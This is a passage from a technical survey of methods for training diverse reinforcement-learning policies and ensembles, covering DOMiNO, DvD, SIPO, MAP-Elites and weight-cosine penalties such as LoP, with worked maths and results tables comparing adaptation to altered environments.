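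Zahavy, Schroecker and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Policies with DOMiNO*, developed the idea into a method that trains all the policies together in one network with the extra input z. DOMiNO stands for Diversity Optimization Maintaining Near Optimality. It solves

maximise ½ Σᵢ minⱼ≠ᵢ ‖ψⁱ − ψʲ‖², with every policy's average task reward at least αv*.

The sum counts only the distance from each policy to its nearest neighbour, so one remote policy cannot make up for a cluster of similar ones. The gradient of this objective supplies a reward for each step,

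r_d = φ(s, a) · (ψⁱ − ψʲ),

where j is now the nearest neighbour of policy i. If policy 1 takes the upper corridor of the maze and policy 2 the lower one, policy 1 earns 0.2 in each upper cell, −0.2 in each lower cell and nothing at the start or goal. When the features are positions and speeds instead of cell labels, the reward keeps growing as the average behaviours move apart.

A second version lets the user set a target distance ℓ₀. It multiplies the diversity reward by 1 − (ℓ/ℓ₀)³, where ℓ is the current distance to the nearest neighbour. The factor is 0.875 at half the target distance and zero at the target. Beyond the target it is negative, which pulls the policies back together. Once the policies are different enough, training can focus on the task.

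*Quality-Diversity Actor-Critic* (2024) points out in its description of DOMiNO that the floor αv* only makes sense when returns are positive. In the maze, the best return is −4, so a 90% floor would be −3.6, which no policy can reach.

Zahavy and colleagues compared several ways of combining the task reward with the same diversity reward, using ten policies for the standing walker. With DOMiNO, each reduction in α increased variety and somewhat reduced reward. With a fixed weighted sum, small changes in the weight made the policies jump from high reward and no variety to the reverse.

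The running robot example shows how such a jump can arise if we add a third policy, a compromise that earns 1 per step and that the discriminator recognises with probability 0.75. For every β, either running or lying down scores higher than the compromise, so maximising the weighted sum never selects it. A floor at half the best return rules out lying down, and the compromise is then the more distinguishable of the two remaining policies.

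SMERL's switch could match DOMiNO's best results, but only with careful tuning. The bonus weight that worked best for ten policies produced no variety in sets of other sizes. Every method in this comparison used DOMiNO's distance reward, so the difference comes from how they combine the rewards, not from the discriminator.

To test adaptation, Zahavy and colleagues changed the walker's body or surroundings in five ways, including motor failures. They ran each of the ten policies for ten episodes, then measured the best one over 40 more. Under small changes, the chosen policy did about as well as a single policy trained only on the task. Under large changes, it earned 1.5 to 2.0 times as much reward, averaged over 20 training runs. The gain is solid, but finding the right policy takes 100 trial episodes, which is easy in simulation but slow on a real robot.

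DOMiNO used features learned by the policy network as a first step towards camera images, where raw pixels make poor features. The resulting policies were a little less diverse in joint positions and speeds, scoring 1.01 compared with 1.21 for policies trained on those measurements directly.

### The volume that a population spans

The average distance between policies can be large even when a population contains near-copies. For example, four policies could consist of two very different behaviours, each duplicated, and the average distance would still be high. DOMiNO avoids this problem by using only each policy's distance to its nearest neighbour. *Diversity via Determinants* (DvD), introduced in *Effective Diversity in Population Based Reinforcement Learning*, avoids it by scoring the population as a whole.

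From each policy's list x of actions in a sample of states, DvD computes the similarity of every two policies,

K_ij = exp(−‖x_i − x_j‖² / 2l²),

which is 1 for identical lists and close to 0 for very different ones. The constant l sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. The diversity score is the determinant of the table of similarities, and training maximises

Σ returns + λ det K.

For two policies with similarity k, the determinant is 1 − k². For three policies with a similarity of 0.5 between each pair, it is 0.5. If any two policies are identical, the determinant is zero, however different the others are. Geometrically, the determinant measures the volume that the policies span, and a duplicate adds no new direction.

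A small decision problem with five optimal policies shows how the determinant differs from average distance. When the policies are plotted by their actions, four are the corners of a square with sides of length 2, and the fifth is its centre. The distances between all pairs add up to 19.3. Replacing the centre with a copy of one corner raises the total to 20.5, so maximising average distance favours a duplicate over the fifth policy. The determinant is positive only when the set contains all five policies.

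For a finite problem with enough optimal policies, the paper proves that some weight λ on diversity makes the best population consist entirely of different optimal policies. The proof does not give the value of λ, so DvD chooses between 0 and 0.5 during training. It tends to use the value that has more often been followed by a higher return, so it favors 0 when diversity doesn't help the return.

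In one test, a wall stood between a moving point and its goal. Heading straight for the goal gains reward fastest at first but leads into the wall. With five policies, DvD got around the wall in all ten training runs. Ordinary evolution strategies, which improve a policy by trying random changes to its weights, stayed stuck behind the wall, as did a version with a bonus for average distance from the other policies.

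In another test, a half-cheetah and an ant earned reward for running either forwards or backwards, and populations of three learned both directions. On four standard tasks that needed less variety, the average-distance bonus stopped the robots from learning, because they kept abandoning successful behaviour for something new. DvD lost little performance compared with ordinary evolution strategies, and its adjustable weight did better than a fixed λ of 0.5 in all five tasks where the paper tested the fixed value.

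On a simulated humanoid, the best of five DvD policies reached a median score of 6,091. The best of five policies trained without a diversity term reached 5,654, and a single policy reached 5,727. DvD's lead is statistically significant over seven training runs, and it is larger than it looks because standing still earns about 5,000. The result shows that variety during training helped one humanoid run faster, but since it covers only the best policy in each population, it doesn't show whether the five policies offered five useful ways of running.

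### When different policies look the same

DvD compares policies by their actions, so the idle footballer's random movements would raise its diversity score too. Maximising such a score may produce policies that a person cannot tell apart, so Fu and colleagues prefer to measure the distance between the states the policies visit.

Their training method, State-based Intrinsic-reward Policy Optimization (SIPO), uses this distance and also reverses the roles in DOMiNO's problem. DOMiNO maximises diversity with a floor on return, whereas SIPO trains policies one after another and solves

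maximise the return of πᵢ, with D(πᵢ, πⱼ) ≥ δ for every earlier policy πⱼ.

D is the diversity score and δ is the required difference. SIPO therefore accepts a strategy with a much lower return if it is the best one that is sufficiently new. This makes SIPO better suited to finding unusual strategies than reliable backups.

Fu and colleagues tried two versions of D. The first subtracts from the reward the average of exp(−d²/2σ²) over the states of an earlier policy, where d is the distance to each of those states and σ sets the scale. The penalty is 1 at distance zero, 0.61 at σ and 0.01 at 3σ. As with a discriminator, extra distance eventually stops earning reward, but the user decides where by choosing σ. The second version, based on the Wasserstein distance, trains a network to give high scores to the new policy's states and low scores to the earlier policy's, and limits how steeply the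 score can change from one state to another. The reward can then keep growing with distance.

Training policies one at a time also makes the problem easier. Ten policies trained together have to satisfy 45 pairwise conditions at once, but the tenth policy trained in sequence has to satisfy only nine. However, an early policy can settle between two good solutions and block both. Fu and colleagues prove that halving δ prevents this, so the total return is at least as high as with joint training. If the jointly trained policies are all at least δ apart, no single policy can be within δ/2 of two of them, so each policy in the sequence can block at most one.

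The proof assumes that each step of training finds the best allowed policy, but training in sequence also did better in a simple navigation test. With four landmarks to discover, four policies trained together found an average of 2.0, and four trained in sequence found 3.5. With five landmarks and five policies, the averages were 2.2 for training together and 4.5 for training in sequence.

The most demanding test used a football simulation. Fu and colleagues counted how many different passing routes each set of four policies used to score, averaged over three training runs:

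| Situation | SIPO, Wasserstein version | SMERL | DvD | Four separate runs, no diversity reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three attackers against one defender | 3.0 | 1.3 | 3.0 | 2.7 |
| Counterattack with full teams | 3.0 | 1.3 | – | 1.7 |
| Corner kick with full teams | 3.0 | 1.0 | – | 2.0 |

DvD needed too much memory for the two larger situations. Repeating ordinary training (last column) gave more distinct strategies than SMERL in all three situations. SIPO's lead over this baseline is small in the first row and clearer in the others. With ten policies in the first situation, SIPO found 5.7 routes, against 3.7 for the method of Masood and Doshi-Velez. SIPO was also the only method that found the "one-two", where a player passes, runs past the defender and receives the ball back, and it did so in every run.

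SIPO also scored well in other environments. On a humanoid, the average difference in joint forces between policies was 0.71 for the Wasserstein version and 0.53 for a competing method that directly rewards different actions. Joint forces are a useful check because SIPO's diversity measure did not receive them as input. In a StarCraft battle, SIPO's more successful version reached a state entropy of 0.072, against 0.070 for the same competing method and 0.042 for SMERL. State entropy is a weaker measure, and Fu and colleagues found that it could not distinguish the passing strategies in football.

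Removing parts of SIPO one at a time showed which ones mattered. Replacing the distance between states with a comparison of actions lowered the number of routes from 3.0 to 2.7 with one defender, to 2.3 in the counterattack and to 1.7 at the corner. Keeping the weight of the diversity reward fixed was worse, with only one route found against one defender and no convergence in the other two situations. The method therefore needs to be able to adjust how much difference counts, as well as measure it well.

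One drawback of SIPO is that training in sequence takes longer when there are enough computers to train all the policies at once.

### Searching for many policies by evolution

Researchers in evolutionary computation approach the same problem by keeping every good solution that differs from the others. They call this quality-diversity search. Its best-known algorithm, MAP-Elites, starts from a behaviour descriptor, a short list of numbers that a person chooses to summarise an episode. For a walking robot, it might be the share of time that each foot touches the ground. MAP-Elites divides the possible descriptors into cells and then repeats four steps:

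1. Copy some of the stored policies.
2. Change the copies at random, or combine parts of two policies.
3. Run each new policy to find its return and its cell.
4. Store the policy if the cell is empty or if it beats the policy already there.

In MAP-Elites, a hopping policy competes only with others that use their feet in the same way, so a faster runner cannot displace it. The method therefore needs no weight to balance return against diversity. The choice of descriptor largely sets that balance instead, because MAP-Elites ignores any difference the descriptor omits.

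Chalumeau, Boige and colleagues (2022), in *Neuroevolution is a Competitive Alternative to Reinforcement Learning for Skill Discovery*, compared four evolutionary methods with four based on mutual information. The evolutionary methods included PGA-MAP-Elites, which adds gradient updates to the random changes, and AURORA, which learns its descriptors from recorded episodes. The mutual-information methods included SMERL and DADS. DADS is related to DIAYN and rewards skills for having predictable and distinct effects. Each method trained for two hours on the same type of graphics card, with five runs per task.

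To score the results, Chalumeau and colleagues divided the descriptors for each task into 1,024 cells and added up the returns of the best policies found in all the cells. The table gives median scores in thousands, which are comparable only within a row:

| Task | SMERL with DIAYN | DADS plus task reward | MAP-Elites | PGA-MAP-Elites | AURORA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant avoiding a trap | 102 | 242 | 453 | 789 | 354 |
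| Ant moving in any direction | 2 | 305 | 304 | 158 | 400 |
| Walker running | 301 | 389 | 645 | 823 | 459 |
| Half-cheetah running | 792 | 831 | 3,050 | 2,980 | 2,450 |

The scoring favours MAP-Elites and PGA-MAP-Elites because they trained with the same descriptors the test used. Chalumeau and colleagues acknowledge this and reduced the imbalance by setting the mutual information methods to vary the robot's position in tasks where the test measured position. They also stored every intermediate policy those methods produced. AURORA learned its own descriptors and still beat the best mutual information method in six of the seven tasks, so shared descriptors cannot explain the whole gap.

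The score also increases with the number of policies, so a few excellent policies score lower than hundreds of moderate ones. The methods often ranked differently when only their best policy counted. On the task where the ant runs forwards, SMERL's best return was 1,710, compared with 1,450 for PGA-MAP-Elites and 425 for MAP-Elites.

DADS's one strong result, on the ant moving in any direction, depended on its settings. When Chalumeau and colleagues tried a range of reasonable settings, MAP-Elites had a clearly higher median score than DADS on every task they tested, including this one.

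They then changed gravity or the strength of one leg and tested the best of each method's stored policies without further training. For changes of less than 50%, the evolutionary methods with gradient updates matched the mutual information methods, and the evolutionary methods without gradient updates did worse. Evolutionary methods gave the best result in 10 of the 12 most extreme cases. With gravity at a quarter of its normal strength, PGA-MAP-Elites lost at most 40% of its return, while the mutual information methods lost at least 60%.

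These numbers are not comparable with those from K-shot adaptation using five or ten policies, because Chalumeau and colleagues ran every stored policy 100 times in the changed environment. A full collection of 1,024 policies therefore needs about 100,000 trial episodes. The result shows that the collection contained a suitable policy, but a damaged robot would also need a quick way to find it. The training also favours simulation. Evolutionary methods can need a hundred times as many environment steps as reinforcement learning, and they kept pace here because a graphics card can simulate many robots at once.

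Having a large collection of skills did not ensure that they could be combined, either. In the last test, a second policy had to get the half-cheetah over a row of hurdles by choosing a new skill every ten time steps. It succeeded only with skills from PGA-MAP-Elites and from DIAYN with an added task reward. The MAP-Elites skills had the highest diversity score on the half-cheetah, but the second policy could not combine them into a jump. Chalumeau and colleagues conclude that neither family of methods is better overall, and suggest combining the large collections of one with the efficient gradient updates of the other.

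These methods can only keep alternatives that the agent finds during training. Finding them is harder in robot manipulation than in walking, since an arm that never touches an object cannot discover different ways of moving it. *Trajectory First* reports that methods which maximise diversity under a constraint on return often explore too little in such tasks and end up with similar policies. It proposes searching over whole trajectories first, then training policies that choose actions step by step.

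## Penalising similar weights

Every method so far compares behaviour, using something such as a discriminator, a set of features or a distance between states. A weight-cosine penalty compares only the weights of two networks, so it needs no extra network and no knowledge of the task. It comes from image classification, where *Learning Neural Network Subspaces* (Wortsman, Horton and colleagues, 2021) used it to train a line of networks in weight space all at once.

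### A line of image classifiers

Two networks trained separately on the same photos tend to make different errors, so averaging their predictions gives better accuracy than either network alone. Averaging their weights instead produces a network no better than an untrained one. This shows that networks on the straight line between two good networks in weight space may not be good themselves.

Wortsman and colleagues trained the line itself. They started from two random weight vectors, θ₁ and θ₂. For each batch of images they drew a random number z between 0 and 1 and mixed the two vectors into one network,

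θ = zθ₁ + (1 − z)θ₂.

They measured the classification loss of this network and updated both ends to reduce it. The whole run takes about as much compute as training one network.

By the chain rule, θ₁ receives z times the gradient at the mixed point and θ₂ receives 1 − z times the same gradient. At z = 0.8, both ends move in the same direction, but θ₁ moves four times as far.

To see how these updates affect the gap between the ends, suppose the loss along some direction in weight space is ½hx², where x is the distance from the lowest point and h is the curvature. The gradient at the mixed point is h(zx₁ + (1 − z)x₂). Averaged over all values of z, the midpoint approaches the lowest point at a rate of h/2, and the gap x₁ − x₂ shrinks at a rate of h/6. Where the loss is flat, h is zero and the gap stays the same. Training on the line therefore pulls the ends together only in directions that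 affect the loss.

### The penalty and its gradient

To keep the ends apart, Wortsman and colleagues added the term

β cos²(θ₁, θ₂), where cos(θ₁, θ₂) = θ₁ · θ₂ / (‖θ₁‖ ‖θ₂‖),

to the loss, usually with β = 1. The squared cosine is 1 when the vectors point in the same or opposite directions and 0 when they are at right angles. They chose zero as the target because separately trained networks have a cosine close to zero.

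A reward for the distance between the ends would be easier to cheat. Many image classifiers use batch normalisation, which rescales the signals inside the network, so multiplying the weights at both ends by ten can leave the outputs unchanged. This would increase the distance tenfold without changing the cosine.

Write c for the cosine, and u₁ and u₂ for the two weight vectors scaled to length 1. The gradient of the squared cosine with respect to θ₁ is

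(2c / ‖θ₁‖) (u₂ − c u₁),

and swapping the subscripts gives the gradient for θ₂. Take θ₁ = (1, 0) and θ₂ = (0.6, 0.8), which have a cosine of 0.6. The gradients are (0, 0.96) and (0.768, −0.576). One step of gradient descent with β = 1 and a learning rate of 0.1 moves the vectors to (1, −0.096) and (0.523, 0.858), and the cosine drops to 0.44.

Each gradient is perpendicular to its own weight vector, so a small step turns the vector without changing its length. The size of the gradient is 2|c|√(1 − c²) / ‖θ₁‖, which is zero when the vectors are orthogonal or identical. Two identical networks therefore incur the largest possible penalty, but the penalty does not push them apart. This mattered little in practice. When Wortsman and colleagues started both ends from the same weights, the final cosine and distance were similar to those from separate starts, probably because a random z moves the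 two ends by different amounts from the first batch, after which the penalty can turn them apart.

The penalty made the line much longer. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photos, the ends finished about 127 units apart with the penalty and 40 without it, while separately trained networks are about 173 apart. On the smaller CIFAR-10 collection, the ends finished 13 units apart without the penalty, but with it they stayed about as far apart as randomly initialised weights throughout training.

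Wortsman and colleagues also averaged the predictions of two networks from opposite sides of the line to check whether they made different errors. Without the penalty, the averaged predictions were not especially accurate, which suggests the networks were too similar. With the penalty, averaging two networks near the ends approached, matched or exceeded the accuracy of a pair trained separately, which takes twice as much training. The midpoint could also be more accurate than a normally trained network. The smaller of the two ImageNet networks needed 200 passes through the data to achieve this. After 100 passes, its line was still slightly less accurate than a normally trained network.

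Networks on the same line that were about equally accurate on clean photos differed in accuracy on photos with added snow or altered contrast. This observation is the most relevant to K-shot adaptation, because a user with some labelled photos from the new conditions could pick a better network from the line without retraining.

### From classifiers to policies

Gaya, Soulier and Denoyer (2021), in *Learning a Subspace of Policies for Online Adaptation in Reinforcement Learning*, applied the same idea to an agent that trains in one environment and then has to work in a changed one. Their Line of Policies (LoP) maximises

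average return over all z − β cos²(θ₁, θ₂).

For robots, they trained it with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common policy gradient method that limits how much each update can change the policy. One round of training works as follows:

1. Draw several values of z evenly from the range 0 to 1.
2. For each value, mix the two weight vectors into a policy, θ = zθ₁ + (1 − z)θ₂.
3. Run each of these policies and record its episodes.
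4. Update θ₁ and θ₂ to increase the average PPO objective minus β cos²(θ₁, θ₂).
5. Update the critic, a separate network that predicts the return, and give it z as an extra input.

LoP uses z to set the weights of the policy network, whereas DIAYN gives z to the network as an input. LoP stores twice as many policy weights as a single policy, but it needed a similar number of environment steps on the simulated robots.

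For K-shot adaptation, the K policies come from evenly spaced values of z. Users can choose K after training, whereas DIAYN fixes its number of skills beforehand. LoP scored higher than DIAYN+R on most of the control tasks Gaya and colleagues tried.

The penalty applies only to the two ends of the line. If these are orthogonal and equally long, the weights of the policies at z = 0.25 and z = 0.75 have a cosine of 0.6, and those at 0.25 and 0.5 have a cosine of 0.89. Yet when Gaya and colleagues tried five policies from each line on altered half-cheetahs, the ends were rarely the best choice. Extending the method to three weight vectors takes more training and did not help overall.

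The argument for LoP is that an agent often has redundant information. Suppose two sensors both report the same number x, and the correct action is x. A policy that computes w₁ × sensor 1 + w₂ × sensor 2 is optimal whenever w₁ + w₂ = 1. The weights (1, 0) and (0, 1) are therefore both optimal, as is every mixture of them, and their cosine is zero. If sensor 1 breaks and reports zero, the policy (1, 0) does nothing and the even mixture acts at half strength, but (0, 1) still gives the correct action. Before the fault, all these policies behave identically, so DIAYN's discriminator could not tell them apart.

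This is the best case for the penalty, because it prepares for a change that can't be predicted from the training environment. But with two sensors, other pairs of weight vectors are also orthogonal, such as (2, −1) and (1/3, 2/3). Both vectors are optimal during training, but neither works properly when sensor 1 fails, and nor does any mixture of them.

### Why the penalty is easy to satisfy

In a space with many dimensions, almost any two random directions are nearly orthogonal. If the first axis lies along the first vector and the second vector is scaled to length 1, their squared cosine is the square of the second vector's first coordinate. The squares of its d coordinates sum to 1, and by symmetry they all have the same expected value, so the expected squared cosine is 1/d.

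| Number of weights | Expected squared cosine | Typical size of the cosine |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.71 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| 10,000 | 0.0001 | 0.01 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.000001 | 0.001 |

Before training starts, the weight vectors of two randomly initialised policies with 10,000 weights each are about half a degree from perpendicular, so the penalty is already close to its minimum.

Training on the line then increases the cosine, because both ends receive updates in the same direction. If two orthogonal vectors of length 1 both gain the same new component of length 1, their cosine rises from 0 to 0.5. The penalty can cancel this increase by giving the two ends opposite values in other weights. This reduces the return least when those weights hardly affect it, and a large network has many such weights.

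*From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (Yunis, 2026) provides evidence for this abundance. One experiment used more than 300 copies of a small image classifier that had split off from a shared training run late enough that averaging their weights gave a better model than the individual copies. The copies differed in hundreds of independent directions, with no sign of a limit.

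Gaya and colleagues report that LoP's cosine term always reached zero by the end of training if β was above zero. Raising β from 0.1 to 10 barely changed the return of an ant in its training environment. This makes LoP easy to tune, especially compared with DIAYN+R, where a large β can ruin performance on the task. However, a cosine of zero is weak evidence that two policies behave differently, since the penalty reaches its minimum whether or not they do. The penalty's gradient is also zero at that point, so it stops making the policies more different.

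### Orthogonal weights that compute the same function

Two policies can have orthogonal weights and still behave identically. A small example is a network with two hidden ReLU units, each of which outputs its input if it is positive and zero otherwise. With input weights (1, −1) and output weights (1, 1), the network computes ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), which is |x|. Swapping the two units changes the input weights to (−1, 1) and leaves the function the same, but the full weight vectors, (1, −1, 1, 1) and (−1, 1, 1, 1), are orthogonal.

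Swapping the two units changes the input weights to (−1, 1) and leaves the output weights at (1, 1), so the network still computes |x|. The full weight vectors before and after the swap are (1, −1, 1, 1) and (−1, 1, 1, 1). Their dot product is −1 − 1 + 1 + 1 = 0, so the penalty is at its minimum even though the two networks compute the same function.

LoP excludes this trick, because it also trains the policies between the ends. A mixture of these two networks has input weights of 2z − 1 and 1 − 2z, and it computes |2z − 1| × |x|:

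| z | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output | \|x\| | 0.5\|x\| | 0 | 0.5\|x\| | \|x\| |

The midpoint outputs zero for every x. If the task requires |x|, the squared error averaged over the whole line is x²/3, so training would move the ends away from this arrangement.

But adding one unused unit is enough to defeat this safeguard. Give both networks a third hidden unit with an output weight of zero, so that nothing it computes reaches the output. Keep the other weights the same in both, and set the third unit's input weight to 2 in one network and −2 in the other:

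| | Input weights | Output weights |
|---|---|---|
| θ₁ | 1, −1, 2 | 1, 1, 0 |
| θ₂ | 1, −1, −2 | 1, 1, 0 |

The dot product is 1 + 1 − 4 + 1 + 1 + 0 = 0. This time every network on the line computes exactly |x|, so the line contains only one behaviour, even though the task loss and the penalty are both as low as they can be. Weight decay, which shrinks all weights slightly at each step, would discourage large unused weights, but it would not make the networks at the two ends of the line behave differently.

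LoP's policies did differ in practice. Gaya and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise which of five half-cheetah policies from one line had produced the states it was shown. It was right 82% of the time in the training environment and 87% in the changed environments, where guessing would give 20%. The rise fits their idea that differences in weights matter most in states the agent did not meet during training. The experiment did not include lines trained without the penalty, so it does not show how much of the difference comes from the penalty and how much from training a line.

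### Weight penalties in ensembles

Mehrtens, González and Mukhopadhyay (2022), in *Improving robustness and calibration in ensembles with diversity regularization*, tested a weight penalty on groups of five image classifiers whose predictions they averaged. Their version, WeightCos, puts the five weight vectors into the rows of a table Θ and maximises

log det(ΘΘᵀ).

This applies DvD's volume idea to weights instead of actions. For two networks, it equals log(‖θ₁‖² ‖θ₂‖² (1 − cos²)), which is higher when the vectors are closer to orthogonal and, as written, also when they are longer. Unlike LoP, it does not constrain the networks between the members.

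The experiments used three kinds of ensemble. In a Deep Ensemble, the five networks are separate. In a TreeNet, they share their lower layers. In a BatchEnsemble, they share nearly all their weights, and each member only rescales the rows and columns of a shared weight matrix.

The comparison included Sample Diversity, a method from the same paper, which shows the networks images of random noise and rewards them for giving orthogonal outputs. The table gives results for heavily corrupted CIFAR-10 images, averaged over three runs. Calibration error is the average gap between a classifier's confidence and its accuracy, so lower is better.

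| Ensemble | Measure | No penalty | WeightCos | Sample Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Ensemble | Accuracy | 54.3% | 53.7% | 57.9% |
| | Calibration error | 0.170 | 0.166 | 0.134 |
| TreeNet | Accuracy | 52.3% | 51.7% | 54.5% |
| | Calibration error | 0.234 | 0.225 | 0.213 |
| BatchEnsemble | Accuracy | 51.2% | 49.9% | 54.5% |
| | Calibration error | 0.285 | 0.182 | 0.175 |

WeightCos did not raise accuracy on these images for any of the ensembles. Its one clear benefit was better calibration in the BatchEnsemble, where calibration error on undamaged images also fell, from 0.097 to 0.022. The calibration gain was smaller on CIFAR-100, which has more categories, and photos of house numbers showed no clear gain. Mehrtens and colleagues also found that WeightCos did not make the predictions of the TreeNet's members more varied.

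They suggest that BatchEnsemble is different because its members cannot easily compute the same function with different weights. Each member can only rescale the common table, so swapping two of its hidden units would mean swapping rows and columns of that table, which would change all the other members too. This is plausible, but they did not report how varied the BatchEnsemble's predictions were with WeightCos, so the improvement in calibration may have another cause.

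The lack of any gain for the Deep Ensemble is consistent with the penalty's success on lines. Separately initialised networks are already nearly orthogonal, so WeightCos had little to change. Training on a line pulls the ends together, and the penalty restores their separation.

More recent work also favours making networks differ in what they compute rather than in their weights, though not in every task. Yunis built some ensembles with projected gradient descent, which restricts the weights during training, and others with CKA, a measure that compares which examples two networks treat as similar. For images, Yunis tested how well a simple classifier could use the networks' internal features on unfamiliar data. The ensembles made with projected gradient descent did not appear to beat ordinary ones that differed only in their random starts, but the CKA ensembles beat the ordinary ones by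 a substantial margin. In language modelling, no version of CKA did better than random starts, and neither did three methods that acted on the models' outputs or on the weighting of training examples.

### Redundancy in policy weights

The same redundancy exists in reinforcement learning. Fraschini (2025), in *Advancing Behavioral Compression in Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning*, generated 50,000 policies with random weights for each of three simulated systems: a car in a valley, a two-jointed arm and the one-legged hopper. Random weight vectors are nearly orthogonal, so almost any pair of these policies would incur little weight-cosine penalty. Yet most earned little reward on the test tasks, and the hopper often fell over.

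To find the unusual ones, Fraschini scored each policy by how many different states it visited and how much its visits differed from those of the whole population. Keeping only the top 5 to 10% preserved most of the best behaviours. A neural network then learned to compress the weights of these policies into one to eight numbers and to rebuild working policies from them. It was trained to reproduce the states the policies visited together, not their exact weights.

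Searching over these few numbers matched or beat standard algorithms in 6 of 12 tasks, though the published curves average only the best 10 of 15 runs. The result suggests that a few numbers can describe much of the variety among thousands of weights. Larger policy networks also did not produce many more high-scoring behaviours at random.

The compressed search never outperformed the best policy in the original collection, a limit that Fraschini calls a behavioural ceiling. Although the collection held many random policies with nearly orthogonal weights, few had the coordination to make the arm extend and retract repeatedly, and the search did much worse than ordinary training on that task.

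### A subspace that grows with new tasks

LoP's successor replaced the penalty with a test of usefulness. Gaya, Doan and colleagues (2022), in *Building a Subspace of Policies for Scalable Continual Learning*, consider an agent that learns a series of tasks and must still be able to do the earlier ones. Their method, Continual Subspace of Policies (CSP), stores several weight vectors, called anchors, and treats every weighted average of them as a possible policy. For each new task, it does the following:

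1. Add a new anchor, starting at the average of the existing ones, and freeze the others.
2. Draw random mixtures of all the anchors, run them on the new task and update only the new anchor.
3. Estimate the return of the best mixture with the new anchor and of the best mixture without it.
4. Keep the new anchor if it improves the estimate by more than a set threshold, usually 10%. Otherwise delete it.
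5. Store the mixing proportions of the best policy for this task.

Since the old anchors never change, the stored proportions always reproduce the old policies, and the agent forgets nothing. The algorithm has no cosine term, and it starts new anchors where such a term would penalise them. The second anchor begins as an exact copy of the first. Even if four existing anchors were orthogonal and equally long, a fifth that started at their average would have a cosine of 0.5 with each. Gaya and colleagues leave controlling the shape of the subspace to future work.

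CSP was tested on series of eight tasks in which a half-cheetah or an ant had an altered body, gravity, friction or controls. On average it kept 5.4 anchors for the half-cheetah and 3.9 for the ant. Its average performance was 1.27 times that of eight separate networks, one per task, for the half-cheetah and 1.11 times for the ant. After a half-cheetah had learned to run in low gravity and to run with tiny feet, the subspace already contained a mixture that earned a high reward with tiny feet in low gravity. In the full series built around this combination, however, CSP reached only 0.69 times the performance of separate networks.

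An anchor that passes the usefulness test does not always add a new behaviour. One half-cheetah series alternated between normal and reversed controls, so its eight tasks were two tasks repeated four times, yet CSP kept an average of 7.4 anchors. The subspace already held a policy for each repeated task, so most of the later anchors probably passed because another million steps of training had raised the return by more than 10%.

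## DIAYN and the weight-cosine penalty tested side by side

When Gaya and colleagues introduced LoP, they compared it with DIAYN+R. They trained policies with each method in one version of a task, then tested them in altered versions not used in training. LoP had the higher average on seven of the eight tasks. Its lead over the best competitor was large on some tasks and negligible on others. The experiment does not show how much of that lead came from the weight-cosine penalty.

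### The tasks and the competitors

The alterations ranged from slightly heavier feet to an unfamiliar maze:

- CartPole, Acrobot and Pendulum are small classic control tasks. Their altered versions had different masses, lengths or forces, such as a pole twice as long.
- The half-cheetah had 16 altered versions. In some, the mass and size of its torso, thighs, shins or feet changed by 25%. In others, gravity or friction changed by 25% or 50%.
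- The ant had eight changes to gravity or friction, and seven versions in which 5% to 35% of its sensor readings were always zero.
- In MiniGrid, agents trained in one maze with two rooms. The tests used three other two-room mazes and three with four rooms.
- In FruitBot, a video game played from images, agents trained on ten levels and then faced three groups of ten new ones.
- In a small corridor maze, new walls appeared after training.

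For K-shot adaptation, Gaya and colleagues usually tried ten policies in each altered environment and kept the best. The robot simulations had no randomness, so one episode per policy was enough. The classic control tasks needed ten episodes per policy, so adapting to a longer pole took 100 episodes. Most results average ten training runs, but those for FruitBot and the corridor maze average five.

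In the classic tasks and MiniGrid, where the agent chooses among a few discrete actions, the comparison included a second version of DIAYN+R in which z is a continuous number instead of a label. The discriminator predicts this number, and the reward decreases as the squared error of the prediction increases.

The robots have continuous actions, which allowed a comparison with a method that Osa, Tangkaratt and Sugiyama published in 2021. It can learn infinitely many solutions, as *DGPO* (2022) notes, because a single policy network receives a continuous z. The method leaves the reward alone and adds

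β log q(z | s, a)

to the policy's training objective, where a is the action that the policy network outputs in state s. The gradient passes through this action into the policy's weights. Suppose q has learned that a harder push with the back leg goes with a higher z. If z is 0.8 but q predicts 0.5, the gradient changes the policy so that it pushes harder at z = 0.8.

DIAYN does the opposite, since its objective subtracts the information an action gives about the skill once the state is known. The term that Osa and colleagues add also affects only the current action, so it doesn't reward a skill for reaching states that would identify it later.

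Gaya and colleagues left out SMERL because it needs the return of a whole episode to determine whether to add the diversity bonus, which does not suit PPO. On the robots, their version of PPO updated the policy after every 20 steps in each of 2,048 parallel simulations.

### Results on the eight tasks

The table gives average scores over the altered environments, and higher is better in every row.

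| Task | Single policy | LoP | DIAYN+R | DIAYN+R, continuous z | Osa and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 143.4 | 149.9 | 168.1 | 156.1 | – |
| Acrobot | −99.7 | −93.2 | −97.0 | −93.6 | – |
| Pendulum | −52.7 | −28.9 | −47.1 | −44.0 | – |
| MiniGrid | 0.169 | 0.447 | 0.248 | 0.443 | – |
| Half-cheetah | 7,697 | 10,589 | 9,680 | – | 9,547 |
| Ant | 3,338 | 4,031 | 3,759 | – | 4,020 |
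| FruitBot | 11.1 | 16.4 | 11.4 | – | – |
| Corridor maze | −83.2 | −29.9 | −42.2 | – | – |

The single policy always came last, as expected, since it had no alternatives to try. LoP came first everywhere except CartPole, but its lead over the next method was below 1% on Acrobot, MiniGrid and the ant.

LoP's most convincing win was on the half-cheetah, where it beat both DIAYN+R and the method of Osa and colleagues in all 16 altered versions. Its margin over DIAYN+R ranged from 5% to 19%. Its scores also varied less between training runs. The standard deviation within each altered version was typically about 420 points for LoP, 1,330 for DIAYN+R and 2,130 for a single policy. However, all 16 tests used the same ten training runs, so the results are not independent.

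In FruitBot, LoP's policies shared the first two blocks of the image network and differed only in the last one. Varying that block's weights along a line was enough to raise the average score by almost half, while DIAYN+R barely raised it.

The corridor maze is similar to the earlier maze with a rock in U2. The agent sees only the five-by-five square around it and loses one point per step, up to 100. The best route during training scores −16. A single policy also scored −16 in one altered maze but failed to reach the goal in the other four. LoP's policies had never encountered a wall in the corridor, so training did not determine how they would respond to one. Policies with different weights probably responded differently.

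Both methods clearly beat the single policy in this maze, but LoP's lead over DIAYN+R is less certain. In the four mazes that blocked the single policy, DIAYN+R's scores had standard deviations of about 30 steps over only five runs.

### More policies to choose from

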